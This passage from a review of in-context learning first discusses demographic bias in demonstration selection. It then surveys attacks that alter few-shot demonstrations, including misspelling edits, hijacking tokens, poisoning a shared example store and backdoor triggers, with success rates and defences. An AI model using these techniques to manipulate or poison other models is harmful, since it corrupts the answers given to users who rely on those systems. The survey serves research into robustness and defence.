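Results from 2025 and 2026 are no more consistent. *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* (2025) tested two models that handle images and text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-Med. No method of selecting demonstrations reliably reduced gaps by gender, race and ethnicity. Clustering reduced the gender and race gaps but also lowered accuracy. Greater imbalance in the demonstrations correlated with larger gaps (0.67), which fits the label-imbalance and group-imbalance explanations. But the selection methods also change which patients appear in the prompt,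 so the correlation doesn't show that imbalance caused the larger gaps.

*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* tested three Gemma models with one or two billion parameters and found accuracy near chance under all four selection rules, regardless of the number of demonstrations. Without demonstrations, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had a demographic parity difference of 0.50 on COMPAS, but its accuracy was 44%. These models perform the task too poorly to show how demonstrations affect fairness in a capable model.

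Retrieval could introduce its own bias, because software that picks similar examples for each query compares vectors that represent the texts, and gendered wording can change these vectors. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) tested this on job searches, including searches in French, where many job titles have masculine and feminine forms. With one retrieval model, changing the gendered form in French moved results by 267 places for short queries and 122 for longer ones. The study tested the ranking of search results, not the selection of examples for prompts. But if retrieval for few-shot prompts reacts in the same way, a man and a woman with otherwise identical records could get different examples.

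The evidence on dialect is weak. Aguirre and colleagues found average gaps of only 2 to 5 points between tweets in African-American and standard American English. But the test set had equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, so random guessing would score about 50, and the average exceeded that only with similar demonstrations. Dialect was a stand-in for race, since the dataset doesn't include the race of the people who wrote the tweets.

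### Benchmarks and real decisions

One objection to tabular tests is that they don't resemble real decisions. Adult's records are more than 30 years old, and an employer or bank would rarely need to guess whether someone earns over $50,000. Results from Cherepanova and colleagues partly support this objection. Without demonstrations, all five language models they tested came closer to demographic parity on the 2018 income data than on Adult. Claude Sonnet's parity ratio was 0.82 on the newer data and 0.50 on Adult, and Mistral 7B's was 0.86 and 0.36. If a gap changes this much between two census datasets, its size on Adult is a poor guide to its size in hiring or lending.

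A controlled test can identify a cause without reproducing a real decision. Hu and colleagues changed only the stated sex in the demonstrations, and GPT-3.5's predictions changed, which showed that the model was using that information. Their test did not establish whether the model would use it to the same extent with a full job application.

*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) comes closer to a real application by changing demographic clues in résumés and checking whether the résumés' ranking for a job changes. An experimenter could test demonstrations the same way by keeping the applicant's résumé fixed and changing only the demographic clues in the example résumés.

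## Examples altered by an attacker

An attacker can alter the demonstrations in a prompt to control a model's answers. In the attacks covered here, the attacker can change the demonstrations but not the instruction or the query. This could happen if an application draws its demonstrations from a shared store that outsiders can edit, or if the attacker publishes a model with built-in demonstrations that users never see.

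Most of these attacks change only the inputs and leave the demonstrated answers correct, so they can't work the same way as permuted labels.

### Measuring an attack

The usual measure counts only the answers that the attack spoiled:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{queries right with clean examples but wrong with altered ones}}{\text{queries right with clean examples}}$$

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 queries correctly with clean examples. With altered examples, it gets 60 of those 80 wrong, along with the 20 it had already missed. The error rate is 80%, but the attack success rate is 60/80, or 75%, because it excludes the 20 queries the model missed without the attack.

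Overall accuracy can also hide a successful attack. If an attacker makes a model label every film review "positive", and half the reviews are positive, accuracy is still 50%. When an attacker targets one class, researchers therefore report accuracy for each class separately.

Some answers would change even after a harmless edit. Comparing the attack with random edits of the same size would show how much of its effect comes from the attacker's choice of edits.

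### Small edits to the inputs

*Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests an attack called advICL on GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B. The attacker may misspell or replace words in the demonstrations, but each edited input must stay similar to the original, as measured by an automatic score. The attacker can see the model's scores for the answer words but not its weights. In one case, LLaMA-7B had to classify an article about a footballer. Edits that included misspelling "River" as "Rievr" in a demonstration about a Romanian river changed its answer from "athlete", with a probability of 89%, to "artist", with 48%.

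In the basic attack, the attacker knows the query and its right answer, and keeps trying edits until the answer changes or the options run out. The result is a worst case for each query. A second version looks for edits that work on 15 sample queries at once, and the researchers then tested these edits on other queries. The table gives results for LLaMA-7B with one, four and eight demonstrations:

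| Task | Success rate, known query | Loss of accuracy, unseen queries |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 59%, 91%, 98% | 73%, 77%, 72% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 42%, 44%, 56% | 15%, 33%, 41% |
| Question types (TREC) | 42%, 78%, 91% | 22%, 41%, 50% |
| Sentence pairs (RTE) | 78%, 99.7%, 100% | 20%, 14%, 10% |

The last column is the fall in accuracy as a share of clean accuracy. With eight demonstrations, for example, accuracy on unseen DBpedia queries fell from 78.6% to 21.7%.

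The 100% success rate on RTE is less impressive because LLaMA-7B scored only 62% on that task with clean examples, and guessing would give 50%. Many of its right answers were probably close calls that a small change could reverse. On unseen film reviews, the attack lowered accuracy from 93.7% to 55.3%. The model may have been guessing or favouring one label, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

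The prompt's format also affects the result. With eight demonstrations, changing the template for film reviews raised the attack's success rate from 56% to 87%, but it also lowered clean accuracy.

Human annotators judged about 90% of a sample of successful attacks to be coherent, grammatical and fluent. A spelling checker would still flag some of the edits, such as "Rievr".

### Pushing every query towards one label

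Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023), in *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, gave the attacker much more power. Their attacker publishes the model, has full access to its internals and adds a few words to each demonstration. The aim is to get the same answer for every query. For film reviews, the researchers chose the added words using only two sample queries and tested them on 1,000 others. A revised version of the paper includes Llama 3.1 8B. These are the accuracies on negative reviews from SST-2 when the target answer was "positive":

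| Model | 2 demonstrations, clean → attacked | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 87.8% → 0.0% | 93.8% → 2.0% | 93.0% → 0.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 81.2% → 42.2% | 81.4% → 19.0% | 82.6% → 0.8% |
| LLaMA 13B | 76.4% → 37.8% | 88.0% → 13.4% | 90.0% → 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0% → 73.4% | 91.6% → 8.2% | 81.0% → 0.0% |

With eight attacked demonstrations, all four models also scored 100% on positive reviews, so they were giving nearly every review the same label. The words still worked when the researchers moved them to different demonstrations, and words chosen on one film-review dataset worked on another.

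The result looks like an extreme label bias. If the model still gives positive reviews a higher "positive" score than it gives negative reviews, calibration could undo the attack. Zhou and colleagues tested other defences but not calibration.

They also tested keyboard typos similar to the advICL edits. With eight demonstrations, these cut the original LLaMA-7B's accuracy on negative reviews from 92.4% to 8.8%. Llama 3.1 8B was much less affected. Its accuracy fell from 97.4% to 83.6% on positive reviews and rose from 81.0% to 85.8% on negative ones. The typos were not chosen separately for each query, so this was an easier test than the basic advICL attack.

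### Poisoning a shared store

An attacker who edits a shared store of examples may not know which queries or model they will be used with. He, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed the ICLPoison attack for this situation in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*. The attacker chooses edits to change the model's internal vectors as much as possible, using an open model as a stand-in for the unknown one. Each example keeps its correct label and gets at most five changes, which are either synonym replacements, altered characters or added tokens.

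The researchers poisoned the whole store and put five randomly chosen examples in each prompt. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they used Llama 2 7B as the stand-in. Random labels, which they tested for comparison, did less damage in all of these cases:

| Model and task | Clean | Random labels | Synonyms | Altered characters | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, film reviews | 88.6% | 82.1% | 18.5% | 26.8% | 20.4% |
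| GPT-3.5, film reviews | 93.8% | 89.7% | 76.8% | 78.3% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4, film reviews | 95.1% | 92.5% | 81.5% | 86.1% | 82.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, news topics | 73.2% | 57.0% | 13.6% | 19.4% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4, news topics | 90.4% | 87.3% | 83.2% | 83.1% | 84.7% |

The results for Llama 2 are strange because a confused model should get about half of the film reviews right, and the examples all had correct labels, so they showed it no pattern of reversed answers. The model may often have written something other than "positive" or "negative", which would count as wrong. The share of permitted answers, which Yang and colleagues measured in their ablations, would show whether this happened. Without it, the Llama 2 results are weak evidence that the attack changed how the model judged the reviews.

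The results for GPT-4 are more plausible. Across five datasets and three kinds of edit, its accuracy fell by between 4 and 16 percentage points. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports a drop of "up to" 10%, but that is closer to the average than to the maximum. GPT-4 may have lost less accuracy because it was more robust, or because the attacker had to rely on a stand-in model. The edits were also less effective when He and colleagues moved them from Llama 2 to other open models, though accuracy still fell by over 30%.

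A backdoor attack is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until a trigger word or phrase appears. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* describes ICLAttack, which needs no extra training of the model. It puts triggers in the demonstrations or prompt, much as DecodingTrust did. Measuring a backdoor requires both the attack's success rate on queries with the trigger and the model's accuracy on ordinary queries. Zhou and colleagues object that such attacks are less practical because the trigger has to be in the user's query. That matters less if the attacker writes the query, for example to get spam past a filter.

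### Whether more demonstrations increase the risk

The success rate of advICL attacks rose with each increase in the number of demonstrations, for all three models on all four tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that more demonstrations make in-context learning less robust. But the attacker could edit every demonstration, so a prompt with eight demonstrations had roughly eight times as many places to make changes as a prompt with one. The experiment doesn't show whether the model became more fragile or the attacker just had more text to edit. A test with a fixed number of edits would distinguish between these explanations.

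With more demonstrations, the attack on unseen queries got stronger on film reviews and question types, stayed about the same on DBpedia and got weaker on RTE, so it didn't show the same steady rise.

Zhou and colleagues also report that more demonstrations make their attack easier, and their film-review results support this. Again, every added demonstration was altered. Their news-topic results include an exception. When the target was "tech", increasing the demonstrations from four to eight raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 20% to 56% on sports articles and from 0% to 30% on world news.

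*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) tested how prompt length affects robustness in small transformers that predict numbers. Models with longer prompts were more robust when the attacker could alter a fixed number of examples, but robustness was about the same at every length when the attacker could alter a fixed share. In that setting, adding examples helped only when it reduced the share the attacker could alter.

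The ICLPoison results from He and colleagues allow a rough check on real text. Poisoning the whole store of examples lowered Llama 2's accuracy on film reviews by 62 to 70 points. If only 10% of the store is poisoned and a prompt contains five random examples, the chance of at least one poisoned example is $1-0.9^5$, or 41%. If one were enough to do the full damage, accuracy would fall by at least 25 points. The reported drop was just over 7% at that level and 15% when a fifth of the store was poisoned. The damage was therefore roughly proportional to the share of poisoned examples, as Anwar and colleagues' results would suggest. This evidence comes from one model and one dataset.

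### Attention to the altered words

One proposed explanation is that the added words draw the model's attention away from the query. Zhou and colleagues compared LLaMA-7B's attention on a clean film-review prompt and an attacked one. In the attacked prompt, two of the added words received the most attention just before the model answered.

This illustration comes from a single prompt. High attention to a word also doesn't show that the word changed the answer, since the information taken from it may have little effect on the output. A stronger test would ablate the heads that attend to the added words and check whether the right answer returns.

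The researchers also use attention to explain why clean examples usually worked better as a defence when they came first. In their illustration, the model attended mainly to the start of the set of demonstrations. But on Llama 3.1 8B, clean examples worked about equally well in either position, so this explanation doesn't hold for every model they tested.

### Misleading cues in the examples

An altered example might also create a spurious cue, a feature that occurs with a label but doesn't cause it. If every favourable review in a prompt mentions an actor's name, a model could learn to associate names with favourable reviews. Fine-tuned models, whose weights have been adjusted on many examples of one task, often learn such cues from their training data.

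Weber and colleagues tested whether models also pick up spurious cues from demonstrations. They compared older, smaller fine-tuned RoBERTa models with LLaMA models and their instruction-tuned versions, Alpaca, on sentence pairs, paraphrases and reading questions. Some datasets contained known spurious cues, and matching "adversarial" datasets were built so that those cues would not help.

First, the models learned from data with the cues and took both kinds of test. The researchers plotted the scores on the adversarial tests against those on the ordinary tests and fitted a line through the origin:

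$$\text{adversarial score} = \beta \times \text{ordinary score}$$

If $\beta$ is 1, the model does equally well on both, so it isn't relying on the cues. The in-context learners had $\beta$ values significantly closer to 1 than the fine-tuned models, although their overall scores were lower. The instruction-tuned models did slightly better than the others.

The adversarial tests might just be harder, so Weber and colleagues also kept the test the same and changed only the source of the examples. Fine-tuned models did much worse when their training data contained the cues. In-context learners did about equally well with either kind of demonstration, although $\beta$ was still slightly below 1.

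This is good evidence that incidental cues in demonstrations don't easily mislead models, but it doesn't contradict the attack results. The cues occurred naturally in the datasets, and a few random examples may not show them clearly enough for a model to detect. An attacker can put the same cue in every example. DecodingTrust's prompts with planted correlations are closer to that situation.

True statements can also mislead a model. In *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-2 models to complete "Rafael Nadal's best sport is". All of them answered "tennis". The small model switched to "basketball" once the prompt included two copies of a sentence saying that Nadal is not good at basketball. The medium model switched after eight copies and the large one after eleven.

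Copying could explain this, because basketball was the only sport named in the prompt. The sentence also isn't a usual demonstration, since it doesn't pair an input with its answer. But it shows that checking the facts in a prompt would not be enough to make the prompt safe.

### When the learned method is itself fragile

A third explanation is that the model learns from the examples correctly, but by a method that isn't robust to false data. Anwar and colleagues studied this with linear regression. Each example pairs a list of 20 numbers, $x_i$, with an answer, $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, where $w$ is a hidden list of weights that differs in every prompt. The model has to work out the rule from the examples and predict the answer for a new list, $x_{\text{query}}$.

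They first analysed a linear transformer, a simplified model with one attention layer and no softmax. After training, its prediction from $M$ examples is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\, x_i^{\top} W x_{\text{query}}$$

where $W$ is a matrix fixed by training. Each example contributes its answer multiplied by a measure of how well its input matches the query, and the model averages the contributions. This is equivalent to one step of gradient descent, a standard way of fitting a rule to data by repeatedly reducing the error.

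Suppose each input is a single number, $W$ is 1 and the hidden rule is $y = 2x$. The prompt has four (input, answer) examples, (1, 2), (−1, −2), (1, 2) and (−1, −2), and the query is 1. Each example contributes 2, so the model correctly predicts 2.

An attacker who wants the model to predict 10 needs the contributions to add up to 40. The three unaltered examples contribute 6 in total, so the altered one has to contribute 34. Changing the first answer from 2 to 34 does this, as does leaving the answer at 2 and changing the input from 1 to 17. One extreme contribution can move the prediction this far because the model averages the contributions. Their median would still be 2.

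Anwar and colleagues prove that, at any point in the linear transformer's training, an attacker can make it predict any number by altering any one example. The attacker needs to change only the example's input or only its answer.

The theorem does not limit how extreme the change can be. In the example above, if the prompt had 40 examples, the attacker would need an altered contribution of 322 instead of 34. A longer prompt therefore makes the attack easier to notice, and a simple check for extreme values might catch it.

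The researchers then attacked transformers with GPT-2's design, trained on the same regression task, and found them fragile too, though in a slightly different way. Altering one input usually brought the prediction close to the attacker's target, but attacks that changed only answers generally needed several examples.

Anwar and colleagues tested whether these transformers use the same method as the linear transformer by giving them attacks calculated from the linear transformer's formula. The attacks made the transformers' predictions less accurate but did not produce the number the attacker chose, which is evidence that these transformers don't simply take one step of gradient descent. Attacks also transferred poorly between these transformers and ordinary least squares, the standard exact method for linear regression, which some researchers had suggested they learn.

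Attacks transferred well between small transformers trained from different random starting points, but poorly between larger ones. Models with the same design and training may therefore learn different methods. Poor transfer is only indirect evidence of this, because two models could use the same basic method with different internal settings.

The explanation is proved for the linear transformer and plausible for the others, but much less certain for language models. The largest transformer in the study had 12.7 million parameters and was not trained on text, while a language model can also use learned associations with words like "warm" and "dull".

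Researchers disagree about whether deeper models are more robust. Li and colleagues treat each layer as one step of gradient descent and prove that deeper linear transformers resist misleading examples better, because they can take smaller, more precise steps. Anwar and colleagues tested models with different numbers of layers and found no consistent improvement. The results may differ because Li and colleagues allow the attacker to use only correct examples that lie very close to the boundary between two classes, while Anwar and colleagues allow any change. The GPT-2 results on Nadal fit Li and colleagues' theory, but larger versions of GPT-2 differ from smaller ones in more than depth.

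### Defences and their costs

A filter can look for text to which a language model assigns low probability. He and colleagues scored film reviews this way, with higher scores for less probable text. Clean examples averaged 5.5, those with synonyms swapped in 6.7, those with altered characters 7.5 and those with added tokens 7.8. These averages are close enough that a strict filter would probably remove some clean examples, especially if users write informally. He and colleagues don't report how many clean examples it would remove.

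Rewriting the examples works better against some edits. When GPT-4 paraphrased the poisoned film reviews, Llama 2's accuracy rose from 20.4% to 80.2% for added tokens, from 26.8% to 60.2% for altered characters and from 18.5% to 52.1% for synonyms. A paraphrase tends to drop stray words but keep the meaning of a badly chosen synonym. Paraphrasing clean examples lowered accuracy on film reviews from 88.6% to 83.1%, but accuracy on the other four datasets changed by less than three points and sometimes improved. Paraphrasing also adds the cost of running a second model to rewrite the stored examples.

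Zhou and colleagues tried adding a few clean examples to a prompt with altered ones. They compared this with Onion, a filter that removes words that don't fit their context. These are accuracies on negative film reviews, where the attack pushed the model towards "positive":

| Model | No attack | Attack | Clean examples first | Clean examples last | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 93.8% | 2.0% | 56.0% | 33.8% | 17.6% |
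| Vicuna 7B | 81.4% | 19.0% | 69.6% | 17.8% | 67.4% |
| LLaMA 13B | 88.0% | 13.4% | 68.4% | 13.2% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.6% | 8.2% | 41.8% | 43.8% | 8.0% |

Clean examples placed at the start recovered much of the lost accuracy in the three older models but less than half of it in Llama 3.1. Clean examples placed at the end, next to the query, recovered none of it in two of the models, which is surprising given recency bias.

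This defence requires examples that the defender knows to be clean. Anyone who has those could use them alone, which would be safer and make the prompt shorter. Adding clean examples makes more sense when a user can't remove the altered ones, as with a publisher's hidden demonstrations.

Adversarial training teaches a model to resist attacks by including altered prompts in its training. In Anwar and colleagues' regression experiments, it made models much more robust, and training on prompts with three altered examples also protected them against attacks that altered seven. Adding it at the end of ordinary training, for 20% more steps, worked about as well as using it from the start. Training against altered inputs reduced accuracy on clean prompts very little, while training against altered answers reduced it moderately. Adversarial training worked best against the kind of change the model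 had trained on. The researchers warn that linear regression is a simple task and that the benefit may not carry over to harder ones.

### Robustness across model versions

In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) tested successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen to see whether newer models resist these attacks without a specific defence. A later revision includes models up to GPT-4o and Qwen3. For classification, they used few-shot prompts with three demonstrations and tried every combination of clean and altered instructions, demonstrations and queries.

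Newer versions were not consistently more robust. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 did worse on altered classification prompts than the June 2023 and January 2024 versions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more robust overall, but larger Llama and Qwen models were not reliably better than smaller ones. These conclusions cover attacks on every part of the prompt, so they don't show how well each version resists altered demonstrations alone.

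Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier assessment of open-source models by Mo and colleagues (2023), which, according to its title, shows the models' vulnerabilities through malicious demonstrations. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B resisted typos much better than the original LLaMA-7B, but a stronger attack, eight demonstrations with specially chosen words, still made it fail completely.
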